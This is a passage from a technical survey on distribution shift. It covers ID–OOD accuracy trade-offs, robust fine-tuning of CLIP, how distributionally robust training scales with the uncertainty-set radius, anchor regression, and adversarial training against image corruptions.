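
### A line across models and a trade-off within one

A line across many models does not rule out a trade-off within each of them. Suppose three networks each have an ordinary and a robust setting, with these accuracies:

| Network | Ordinary setting, ID / OOD | Robust setting, ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% / 60% | 78% / 62% |
| Medium | 88% / 70% | 86% / 72% |
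| Large | 95% / 80% | 93% / 82% |

Across the six results, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.96. Yet in every network, the robust setting lowers ID accuracy by two points and raises OOD accuracy by two points. The correlation is still high because accuracy varies much more between networks than between settings of the same network. The large network with the robust setting is the best choice for a developer who cares about accuracy under shift.

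Miller and colleagues compared mostly ordinary models, so their experiments don't directly show how a model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy change with the radius of the uncertainty set.

### Fine-tuning CLIP

CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, provides a well-studied example of a trade-off within one model. It learned from pairs of images and captions on the web. It can classify a photograph "zero-shot", without training examples for the task, by checking which caption fits best, such as "a photo of a lemon". Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples, here from ImageNet. (ImageNet counts as the ID data throughout, although the zero-shot model did not train on it.)

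Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, compare the results for a small version of CLIP:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 63.4% | 75.9% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new test set) | 55.9% | 64.7% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 69.3% | 57.0% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3% | 39.8% | 47.1% |
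| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 44.5% | 39.5% | 46.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a model got them wrong) | 31.4% | 20.0% | 31.9% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 48.7% | 44.2% | 52.4% |

Fine-tuning raised ID accuracy by 12.5 points and lowered average OOD accuracy by 4.5 points. OOD accuracy rose by 8.8 points on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet, but fell on the other four sets. Whether ID and OOD accuracy rise together can therefore depend on the shift, even within the same training run.

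Wortsman and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Going from a very low rate to a moderate one raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy under shift by 8. Two of the higher rates differed by just 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points in accuracy under shift, so ImageNet accuracy alone was not enough to choose the better one.

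Their remedy, WiSE-FT, produced the last column of the table. It averages the parameters of the zero-shot model, $\theta_0$, and the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the interpolated model beat both the original and the fine-tuned model on all six test sets. Ordinary fine-tuning was therefore not on the Pareto curve, and much of its apparent trade-off came from the training method. Results were similar for a much larger CLIP model. Fine-tuning raised its ID accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its OOD accuracy from 73.4% to 68.6%, while interpolation gave 86.8% ID and 76.9% OOD.

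Averaging the parameters of two networks usually gives a useless network. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that it works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model and accuracy stays high along the line between the two models. They also found the models make different mistakes. In a simpler version, where fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model is more confident under shift. The averaged model's predictions therefore tend to match those of whichever model is better suited to the image.

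Some trade-off remains. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) found in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* that a medium-sized CLIP model had its highest ID accuracy at a mixing weight of $\alpha=0.5$ and its highest OOD accuracy at $\alpha=0.3$. They propose a separate mixing weight for each image, which favours the fine-tuned model when the image resembles training examples that only the fine-tuned model got right. On the small CLIP model, this method had higher OOD accuracy than averaging the parameters (52.0% compared with 50.5%) but slightly lower ID accuracy (77.6% compared with 77.9%).

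None of these methods trains against an uncertainty set, so their results are only indirect evidence about robust training. But $\alpha$ is somewhat like the radius of such a set, and over much of $\alpha$'s range, moving away from the ordinary fine-tuned model improves accuracy both on the training distribution and under shift.

### Inverse patterns and choosing models by ID accuracy

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed trade-offs because of the models they compared. They took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random starting point. They retrained only the last layer of each network, ten times for each length of training from one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They then trained 24,000 more with an added penalty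 that pushes classifiers trained together to rely on different features.

In nearly all of the ten networks, ordinary classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, although the differences in ID accuracy were small. The more diverse classifiers showed the pattern clearly. In some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks and kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band and the inverse pattern disappeared.

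They also trained standard models on five other datasets and recorded both accuracies after every epoch. The trade-off was clear on Waterbirds, where group DRO also lowers ID accuracy, and on a task of classifying research abstracts from later years. On a dataset of online comments, it was clear when they fine-tuned the whole network but minimal when they trained only the last layer. On yearbook portraits, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the best models. There was little sign of a trade-off on hospital records.

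A linear example shows how ID and OOD accuracy can either rise together or trade off. Suppose the label equals a reliable feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a spurious feature equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in training. A model that uses only the reliable feature has a squared error of 1 on any distribution. Adding the spurious feature lowers the ID error to 0.2. If the spurious feature's noise grows to a standard deviation of 1 under shift, the OOD error is 0.68, so the feature still helps on both distributions. If it grows to 2, the OOD error is 2.6, so the feature helps ID but hurts OOD. Teney and colleagues accordingly expect positive correlations under mild shifts and inverse ones under larger shifts.

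Miller and colleagues note that where the linear trend holds, picking the model with the best ID accuracy also picks the best one under shift. Many benchmarks select models this way by default. Where the relationship is inverse, the same rule discards the best OOD models before anyone tests them under shift, so the trade-off doesn't show up in the remaining results. In the earlier example with two classifiers, the rule would always keep A over B. Finding out which case applies requires some labelled data from the shifted distribution.

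Teney and colleagues say they cannot estimate how common inverse patterns are. On Camelyon17, methods that use extra knowledge about the task beat both the best ID accuracy and the best OOD accuracy that Teney and colleagues obtained, so the trade-off they found is not a limit of the task.

### Label noise and nuisance features

Wrong labels can also reverse the slope. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was spuriously related to the label. With correct labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. They then corrupted labels with 50% probability. Among the networks that fitted all the corrupted training labels, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was weaker but still positive among networks that did not fit them all because of early stopping, stronger regularisation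 or smaller size.

A network that memorises a wrong label has to use nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, because the features that determine the class point to the right label. Nuisance features may do little harm on ID data, but a shift that moves many of them slightly in a harmful direction can change the prediction, much as an adversary does with the weak features described by Tsipras and colleagues.

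For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the shift moves an example from the positive to the negative side with a probability of at least

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau m-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, with weights between $\tau$ and $M in absolute value. The shift moves each of these features against the sign of its weight by $m$ on average, with a spread of $\sigma$. The bound requires $C\le \tau m k$, where $C$ is the highest score of any example before the shift. If all the weights are 1, $m=0.2$, $\sigma=1$ and $C=10$, the probability is at least 39% with 100 nuisance features and nearly 100% with 1,000.

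The bound requires a shift that pushes against the weights, and this shift harms only positive examples, because it moves negative ones further from the boundary. A 50% corruption rate is also extreme. But the mechanism gives reason to doubt that more data will remove the trade-off, since a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a linear simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, adding data with the same error rate raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

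### Whether the line holds for current models

*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on shifts of gradually increasing strength, still finds that ID and OOD accuracy are correlated. Larger models did better under shift, but in one model family the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36 once ID accuracy was held fixed, so the larger models in that family were no more accurate under shift than their ID accuracy would predict. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link as so well established that it removes the effect of ID accuracy before comparing results on different shifted datasets.

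The line may partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and proves that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks checked in the paper still show the line. A positive correlation on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that models will cope when a spurious feature becomes misleading.

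An average over a whole test set can also hide subsets on which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They used some models for the search and others to check the result. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset with 77% of the images. On animal photographs from a new camera location, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset with 16% of the images. In a set of sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images.

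A search designed to find inverse subsets will tend to find some, so their size is more informative than their existence. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was weak on the images that models misclassified most often, so the inverse subsets are not simply the hardest examples. Across all X-rays, choosing the model with the best ID accuracy still works well. But models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions around the lungs and heart, so a different model could be better for a hospital that sees many such patients.

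Recent vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can also show a trade-off during fine-tuning. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two of them, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on images with misleading cues. As the variety of cues in the training set grew, both models became more accurate on images with new kinds of misleading cues and less accurate on images without any.

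## How gain and cost change as the radius grows

The effect of robust training on a model depends on how far it moves the model from the ERM solution. When the loss is smooth, a small first step raises ID loss very little and can lower the loss under shift by much more. Further steps raise ID loss more and reduce the loss under shift less, and a large enough step makes the model worse even under the shift it was meant to handle.

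### Why a small radius is cheap

Suppose a model has one parameter $x$, and ERM picks the value $x_0$ with the lowest ID loss. If the loss is smooth, its slope at $x_0$ is zero, so when robust training moves $x$ from $x_0$ by a small amount $h$, the ID loss rises by only about $\tfrac12 c h^2$, where $c$ is the curvature of the ID loss at $x_0$.

The loss under a shifted distribution usually has its minimum away from $x_0$, so its curve slopes at $x_0$. If the curve slopes down with steepness $s$ in the direction of the move, the shifted loss falls by about $sh$. When the radius is small and $h$ is proportional to it, the gain grows in proportion to the radius and the cost grows with its square, so halving the radius halves the gain and cuts the cost to a quarter.

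The gain does not extend to every shift. Any shift that makes some examples slightly more common and others slightly less common has an opposite shift, and a model's average loss over the two is exactly its ID loss. A small change to the model barely affects its ID loss, so any improvement under one shift is matched, to a first approximation, by an equal worsening under the other. Robust training improves performance under the shifts where the loss would have been highest and gives up some performance under favourable ones. The model's sensitivity, which is the rate at which its worst-case loss rises as the uncertainty set grows from zero, falls in proportion to the radius.

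### A worked example

Let the loss under a shift of size $t$ be

$$\ell_t(x)=\frac{x^2}{2}+t(1-x),\qquad 0\le x\le 1.$$

With no shift, the loss is $x^2/2$, so ERM gives $x=0$. Robust training minimises the worst-case loss over all shifts from 0 to $\rho$. The largest shift is always the worst, so training minimises $x^2/2+\rho(1-x)$, which gives $x=\rho$ for any radius $\rho$ up to 1.

| Radius ρ | ID loss | Loss under a shift of 0.3 | Loss under a shift of 0.6 |
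|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.275 | 0.545 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.255 | 0.465 |
| 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.300 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.435 | 0.465 |

Under a shift of 0.3, the best radius is 0.3, which lowers the loss by 0.045. A radius of 0.1 achieves more than half of this gain and raises the ID loss by only a ninth as much as a radius of 0.3 does. At 0.6, twice the size of the shift, the gain disappears. At 0.9, the robust model is worse than ERM on both distributions.

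The gain over ERM under a shift of size $t$ is $t\rho-\rho^2/2$, and the ID cost is $\rho^2/2$. The gain peaks at $\rho=t$ and falls to zero at $\rho=2t$, though the factor of two is specific to this loss. If the shift goes the other way, with $t=-0.3$, training at radius 0.3 raises the shifted loss by 0.135, three times the ID cost.

When the radius is small, the gain is proportional to it only if the true shift stays fixed. If the modeller sets the radius equal to the shift, the gain and the ID cost are both $\rho^2/2$, so both are very small when the shift is tiny.

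### Mean and variance of the reward

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove a general version of this argument. They choose a decision $x$ to maximise a reward $r(x,Y)$ that also depends on a random outcome $Y$. Their adversary may reweight the data $P_n$ into any distribution $Q$, but pays for the change:

$$\max_x\;\min_Q\;\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r(x,Y)]+\frac1\delta\,D_\phi(Q\,\|\,P_n)\Big\}.$$

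Here $D_\phi$ is an f-divergence defined by the convex function $\phi$. A larger $\delta$ penalizes the adversary less for reweighting, so $\delta$ acts like a radius, although it isn't one. Setting $\delta=0$ gives ERM.

For small $\delta$, the inner minimum is approximately

$$\mathbb E_{P_n}[r]-\frac{\delta}{2\phi''(1)}\,\mathrm{Var}_{P_n}[r].$$

Robust training near ERM therefore maximises the mean reward minus a penalty on the variance of the rewards. Variance matters because reweighting the examples can change the mean reward only if their rewards differ.

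If $\phi$ is scaled so that $\phi''(1)=1$ and data is unlimited, Gotoh and colleagues' theorem implies that a small $\delta$ lowers the mean reward by about $K\delta^2/2$ and the variance by about $2K\delta$, where $K$ is a constant that depends on the problem. Each unit of variance removed therefore lowers the mean reward by about $\delta/4$ on average, so the first reductions in variance barely affect the mean.

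The theorem requires a reward that is smooth and strictly concave in $x$, a smooth $\phi$, independent examples and a large sample. Deep networks do not meet the concavity condition. The theorem also covers only small $\delta$, and its mean and variance are those of the reward on new data from the training distribution. It therefore shows directly that rewards vary less on ID data. This implies lower sensitivity to shift only for small reweightings.

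With a finite sample of $n$ examples, robustness also changes the mean reward by an amount of order $\delta/n$, which can be positive or negative. When it is positive, a little robustness raises the mean. Gotoh and colleagues found this with logistic regression, a linear method for predicting classes, on 569 breast cancer cases. At $\delta=0.2$, the expected log-likelihood was 1.1% better than with ordinary training and its variance was 33% lower. At $\delta=0.4$, the expected log-likelihood was about the same as with ordinary training and its variance was almost 40% lower.

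The argument applies to the loss used in training. Loss and accuracy can rank models differently, so accuracy may have a nonzero slope at the ERM solution. A small radius could then raise or lower ID accuracy in proportion to the radius, even though it changes ID loss much less.

### Using the frontier to choose the radius

Choosing $\delta$ by mean reward alone ignores the main benefit of robust training. Gotoh and colleagues instead plot the mean reward against its variance for a range of values of $\delta$. They estimate this frontier with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one:

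1. Draw $n$ examples from the data at random, with replacement.
2. Find the robust decision on this resample for each $\delta$.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of each decision's reward on the original data.
4. Repeat many times and average, adding the variation in the mean between resamples to the variance.

The modeller then picks a point on the frontier, usually before further reductions in variance require large sacrifices in average performance. In simulations of an inventory problem, the estimated frontier matched the shape of the true one more closely as the sample grew from 10 to 50 examples.

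They also applied the method to an investor dividing money among ten industries, using only 50 months of returns. Setting $\delta=3$ lowered the estimated variance of the investor's utility by 42% and its mean by just 0.07%. They considered values of $\delta$ between 2 and 5 reasonable. Choosing $\delta$ by mean utility alone would have given the non-robust solution, $\delta=0$.

A common alternative is to make the uncertainty set just large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% probability. For the investor, these sets correspond to $\delta$ values of 55, 58 and 63, more than ten times the upper end of the range Gotoh and colleagues recommend. The resulting portfolios had low variance but much lower expected utility. The confidence level does not depend on the decision being made, so there is little reason to expect it to give a good balance.

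Gotoh and colleagues then tested the portfolios on three later periods of about four years each. In all three, a larger $\delta$ lowered both the mean utility and the variance. Robust training made the results steadier but did not raise the mean, even though returns may well have shifted between the training and test periods.

### How the scaling depends on the uncertainty set

In their 2026 work on robustness measures, Gotoh and colleagues extend the argument to other uncertainty sets. For a small radius $\rho$,

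$$\text{worst-case loss}\approx\text{ID loss}+g(\rho)\,S(x),$$

where $S(x)$ is the model's sensitivity and $g$ depends on how the set measures distance. For smooth f-divergences, $g(\rho)=\sqrt\rho$ and the sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. For Wasserstein distance and for total variation, which adds up the changes in probability, $g(\rho)=\rho$.

Whether the ID cost grows with the square of the radius therefore depends on how the radius is measured. In an f-divergence ball of radius $\rho$, the model moves by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\rho$, so the ID cost grows in proportion to $\rho$ and the sensitivity falls by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\rho$. The asymmetry is the same in either case, because the cost is proportional to the square of the fall in sensitivity.

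In-distribution performance can fall slowly at first and then quickly as the radius grows. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a shop that must order stock before it knows the demand, which is usually low but occasionally very high. They use an f-divergence ball based on the squared change in each weight.

| Radius | Expected profit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 211 |
| 0.114 | 10.3 | 190 |
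| 1.7 | 3.3 | 186 |

The first step reduces expected profit by 22% and sensitivity by about 10%. Increasing the radius further to 1.7 removes two thirds of the remaining profit and lowers sensitivity by only another 2%. Changing the problem itself can lower sensitivity without reducing expected profit. If the shop can buy the right to return unsold stock at a fair price, the order that had a sensitivity of 186 has one of 178.

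The type of set can reverse the direction in which the model moves. The ERM solution is to order 24 units. At a radius of 1.7, the set in the table raises the order to 44, which protects the shop against running out when demand is high. A different set, which only caps how much more likely any outcome can become, lowers the order to 18 at a radius of 0.45. This set measures sensitivity by the gap between the average cost and the lowest possible cost, which does not account for the rare, very expensive outcomes. By the sensitivity measure in the table, an order of 18 is less robust than the ERM solution.

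Some uncertainty sets have no effect until the radius is large. For a Wasserstein ball with $p=1$, the shop's sensitivity is the same for every order between the lowest and highest demand in the data. Changing the order within these limits does not reduce sensitivity, so robust training keeps the ERM solution over a wide range of radii. At still larger radii, the order moves outside these limits, which Gotoh and colleagues do not consider sensible.

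A sharp corner in the ID loss can also produce a jump. Li and colleagues give an example with loss $|1-xz|$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and the training data always have $z=1$. ERM picks $x=1$. Lowering $x$ by $h$ raises the ID loss by $h$, however small $h$ is. For a Wasserstein ball with $p=1$ and radius $\rho$, the worst-case loss is $1-x(1-\rho)$. Robust training therefore keeps $x=1$ at every radius below 1 and switches to $x=0$ above 1, raising the ID loss from 0 to 1 at once. Because of the thresholds in Tsipras and colleagues' task, the increase in ID loss doesn't follow a simple square law there either.

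### A bound for one target distribution

The frontier shows how sensitivity falls, but a modeller usually wants to know how a model will do on one particular shifted distribution $Q$. Written out, Li and colleagues' bound for this case is

$$\text{excess loss under }Q\;\le\;L\max\{W_1(P,Q)-\rho,\,0\}+\Lambda_\rho+(J_P-J_Q)+\text{sampling error}.$$

The excess loss is the model's loss under $Q$ minus the lowest loss any model could have under $Q$. $W_1(P,Q)$ is the Wasserstein distance from the training distribution $P$ to the target distribution $Q$, and $L$ is an upper limit on how fast any model's loss can change as an example moves. $J_P$ and $J_Q$ are the lowest possible losses under $P$ and $Q$, so their difference does not depend on the training method.

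The first term, for coverage, is zero once the ball contains the target. The second, $\Lambda_\rho$, is the penalty for robustness, which equals the best ID model's worst-case loss within the ball minus its ID loss.

The bound is also lowest when the radius equals the size of the shift, $\rho=W_1(P,Q)$, as in the quadratic example. Until the ball reaches the target, the coverage term falls at the rate $L$ and the penalty rises no faster than $L$, so their sum cannot rise. Beyond that radius, only the penalty changes, and it cannot fall. The bound improves on ERM's only if the best ID model is less sensitive to shifts than $L$ allows.

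Because this is only an upper bound, a model with a higher bound is not necessarily worse. Suppose the target data in the example with loss $|1-xz|$ always have $z=1.2$. ERM and robust training at radius 0.5 both pick $x=1$ and have an excess loss of 0.2, but ERM's bound is 0.2 and the robust bound is 0.5. In this example, the robust bound is at least as high as ERM's for every target.

### Setting the radius from partial knowledge

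Modellers cannot tell from training data alone how large a future shift will be, so Li and colleagues consider modellers who know either the shift's size or its direction.

If the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, the obvious choice is to set the radius to that size. The ball then contains the target whatever the direction, so the coverage term is zero.

A modeller may know the direction of a shift but not its size, as when a retailer expects demand to rise but doesn't know by how much. The modeller can then guess a target distribution and set the radius to its distance from the training data. However, the ball also includes equally large shifts in every other direction, such as a fall in demand. Robust training guards against these too, and the penalty can be large if one of them would be much more harmful than the expected shift.

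Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, which has no radius. The modeller sets a target loss $\tau$ slightly above the lowest achievable training loss, and the method finds the model with the smallest $k$ such that

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\le\tau+k\,W_1(Q,P_n)\quad\text{for every }Q.$$

This limits how fast the loss can rise as the shift grows, for shifts of any size. A higher $\tau$ allows a lower $k$, so $\tau$ controls the trade-off as the radius does in DRO.

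When the modeller knows the size of the shift, the comparison of bounds favours DRO, because its coverage term is zero while the corresponding term for robust satisficing is $k$ times the distance. When the modeller knows the direction of the shift but underestimates its size, robust satisficing can have the lower bound. Ignoring sampling error, this happens if the guessed distance is at most $1-k/L$ times the true distance. For example, if $k$ is half of $L$, the guess must be at most half the true distance. If the guess is correct or too large, the theory does not determine which bound is lower.

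Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the actual costs of stocking a network of locations before demand rises. Robust satisficing was cheaper than DRO when early orders cost little and the planner greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and DRO eventually became cheaper when the planner overestimated the rise.

### The radius and the amount of data needed

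The sampling error in Li and colleagues' bound does not depend on the radius, but in problems with a sequence of decisions, the radius can affect how much data training needs. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that learn by acting in a shared environment. Each agent guards against changes in the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next. The uncertainty set includes all transition probabilities within a radius $\sigma$ of those in training, except those that allow transitions that are impossible in training.

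Their upper bound on the number of training episodes includes a term that depends on the radius $\sigma$ and the number of steps $H$ in an episode. For total variation, this term is proportional to $\min\{H,1/\sigma\}^4$, so with ten steps, raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 divides it by 16. For the f-divergence based on squared changes, the factor is $(1+\sqrt\sigma)^4$, and the same increase in radius makes it 46% larger.

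A larger total-variation radius can make learning easier because the adversary can shift more probability to the worst outcome at every step. Distant rewards then contribute less to the return an agent can guarantee, so the agent has less to learn about them. Easier learning does not imply a higher guaranteed return or better performance in the training environment.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested their method with total-variation sets. It was much more resilient to changed transitions than a non-robust learner of the same kind, and its performance was close to that of a robust method that stores an exact value for every situation and action.

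### Anchor regression

For anchor regression (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019), a theorem describes the uncertainty set exactly at every radius. The method predicts a number $Y$ from features $X$ with a linear model. During training only, it also uses an anchor $A$, a variable such as date or location that influences the data but that the other variables do not influence.

Let $e=Y-X^\top b$ be the error of a model with coefficients $b$. Anchor regression splits the error into the part that the anchor predicts and the rest, and minimises

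$$\mathbb E\big[(e-\mathbb E[e\mid A])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[e\mid A]^2\big].$$

If the anchor is the date, the second term is large when the model predicts too high on some days and too low on others. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how heavily such errors count.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, when the data follow a linear causal model, this objective equals the highest mean squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts lie in the directions in which the anchor already moves the data, and their maximum size is proportional to $\sqrt\gamma$. Quadrupling $\gamma$ therefore doubles the size of the largest shift in the set.

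At $\gamma=1$, the two parts have equal weight and the method is ordinary least squares, the ERM solution. ERM corresponds to $\gamma=1$ rather than $\gamma=0$ because the training data already contain the anchor's usual variation. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, which minimizes the error that the anchor predicts. Under further conditions, this limit recovers the causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ and protects against shifts in $X$ of any size.

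In one of their examples, the anchor is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a hidden variable $H$ affects both the feature and the outcome:

$$X=A+H+\text{noise},\qquad Y=X+2H+\text{noise}.$$

$H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. A shift of size $t$ replaces $A$ with $t$. Minimising the objective gives the coefficient $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$, from which the mean squared errors follow.

| γ | Largest shift guarded against | ID error | Error under a shift of 2 | Error under a shift of 5 |
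|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 1 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 14.33 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 3.75 | 4.50 | 9.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 6.67 |
| 25 | 5 | 4.72 | 4.74 | 4.85 |
| ∞ | no limit | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 adds 0.08 to the ID error and removes 0.50 from the error under a shift of 2. Raising it again to 4 adds another 0.25 and removes only 0.17. The best $\gamma$ for each shift is again the smallest one that covers it. Unlike in the quadratic example, the ID error levels off as $\gamma$ grows, because the coefficient converges to the causal effect of 1. Under a shift of 2, even infinite $\gamma$ gives an error no higher than that of least squares.

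This protection depends on the direction of the shift. In another example, where both the anchor and the shift act on the hidden variable, a model that uses the true causal effect of $X$ does worse than least squares at every shift size. Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ does slightly worse than least squares under small shifts and better under medium and large ones.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested anchor regression on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The model predicted rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the date as the anchor. They split the data into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and calculated the average squared error for each day.

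As $\gamma$ grew, errors fell on the worst days and rose slightly on the best days. The 90% quantile of the daily errors, the value that nine days in ten stay below, was lowest at a $\gamma$ of about 2, where it was 10% lower than with least squares. The 5% quantile, which describes the easiest days, was lowest at a $\gamma$ of about 0.35, which is less robust than ERM.

For Gaussian data, their theory directly gives the best $\gamma$ for each quantile, which is 2.7 for the 90% quantile and 0.004 for the 5% quantile. These values were roughly right for the hard days and far off for the easy ones. They advise choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held out from training. All of a day's data should go into either the training set or the held-out set, so that the test measures performance on new days. The chosen $\gamma$ will suit future data only if future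 days differ from one another much as past days did.

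## Whether protection against small input changes carries over to natural shifts

Adversarial training guards against the worst change to an image within a very small radius. Fog, motion blur and unusual backgrounds change an image far more than that, so the training objective does not ensure robustness to them. In experiments, adversarial training sometimes helps with such shifts and sometimes makes a model worse, depending on the shift, the dataset and the radius.

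### Corrupted images at different radii

The clearest benefit appears in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* by Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021). They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the test set with 15 artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as JPEG compression, and no adversary tailors them to the model.

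With ordinary training, the network had 95.1% ID accuracy and about 74.5% accuracy on the corrupted images. Adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ raised accuracy on the corrupted images by about 8 points, to 82.7%, and lowered ID accuracy by 1.8 points, to 93.3%. At the usual radius of 8/255, accuracy on the corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly worse than with ordinary training. Many earlier studies concluded that adversarial training does not help with corruptions, but they tested published networks without adjusting the radius.

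Training with the small radius also made the network's confidence more reliable on corrupted images. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 16.6 to 10.8 percentage points on those images, though it rose from 2.9 to 3.9 points on ordinary ones.

Results were slightly better when the limit applied to the Euclidean size of the change instead of to each pixel. The table gives accuracy on all 15 corruptions and on five of them.

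| Euclidean radius | All 15 | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Frost | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.6% | 47.1% | 79.3% | 80.6% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | 59.6% | 86.0% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 79.7% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 73.7% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 44.0% |

Average accuracy across the corruptions peaks at a radius of 0.1, where ID accuracy is 93.6%. But the best radius ranges from about 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels. Accuracy on fog and low contrast falls at every radius. At 0.1, the network gains 36 points on Gaussian noise and loses 11 on fog, so a developer who mainly expects fog would do better with ordinary training.

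Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar curve with a per-pixel limit. They trained ResNet-18 at every radius from 0 to 12/255 in steps of 1/255, and a larger network at every second step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C peaked at 2/255 for both, at 82.0% and 84.0%, and fell to 69.4% and 68.5% at 12/255. Their ordinary networks scored only 66.0% and 58.5%, but had trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 200 and had unusually low ID accuracy. The comparison with them therefore exaggerates the gain from adversarial training, but this doesn't affect the decline at larger radii.

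Protection against attacks needs a much larger training radius. In the same experiments, the ResNet-18 that best withstood attacks of 4/255 was trained at 8/255. Choosing the network with the best robust accuracy would therefore mean choosing one trained well past the radius at which accuracy on corrupted images peaks.

Kireev and colleagues found almost no effect on the larger photographs of ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with a hundred classes. With the best per-pixel radius, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7%, while ID accuracy fell from 86.6% to 86.5%. With a Euclidean limit, accuracy was 48.4% on corrupted images and 86.3% ID. When they ran a related method three times on CIFAR-10, the results had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the 0.2-point gain with the per-pixel radius could be chance.

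Even on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training is not on the Pareto curve for ID accuracy and accuracy under corruption. AdvProp, a variant that keeps separate normalisation statistics for ordinary and attacked images, had 94.7% ID accuracy and 82.9% accuracy under corruption, both higher than plain adversarial training with a per-pixel limit. AugMix trains on mixtures of randomly edited copies of each image and can add a penalty for inconsistent predictions. With that penalty it reached 95.0% and 88.6%, with almost no loss of ID accuracy. On ImageNet-100 it raised both accuracies, to 88.4% and 59.3%. Some of AugMix's edits resemble the test corruptions, which may inflate its results.

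Adversarial training and data augmentation can work together. Kireev and colleagues developed a version of adversarial training that perturbs the network's inner layers as well as its input. Adding it to AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by another 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on ImageNet-100, but lowered in-distribution accuracy by 0.2 and 1.3 points, respectively.

### Why a tiny ball helps, and why a larger one stops helping

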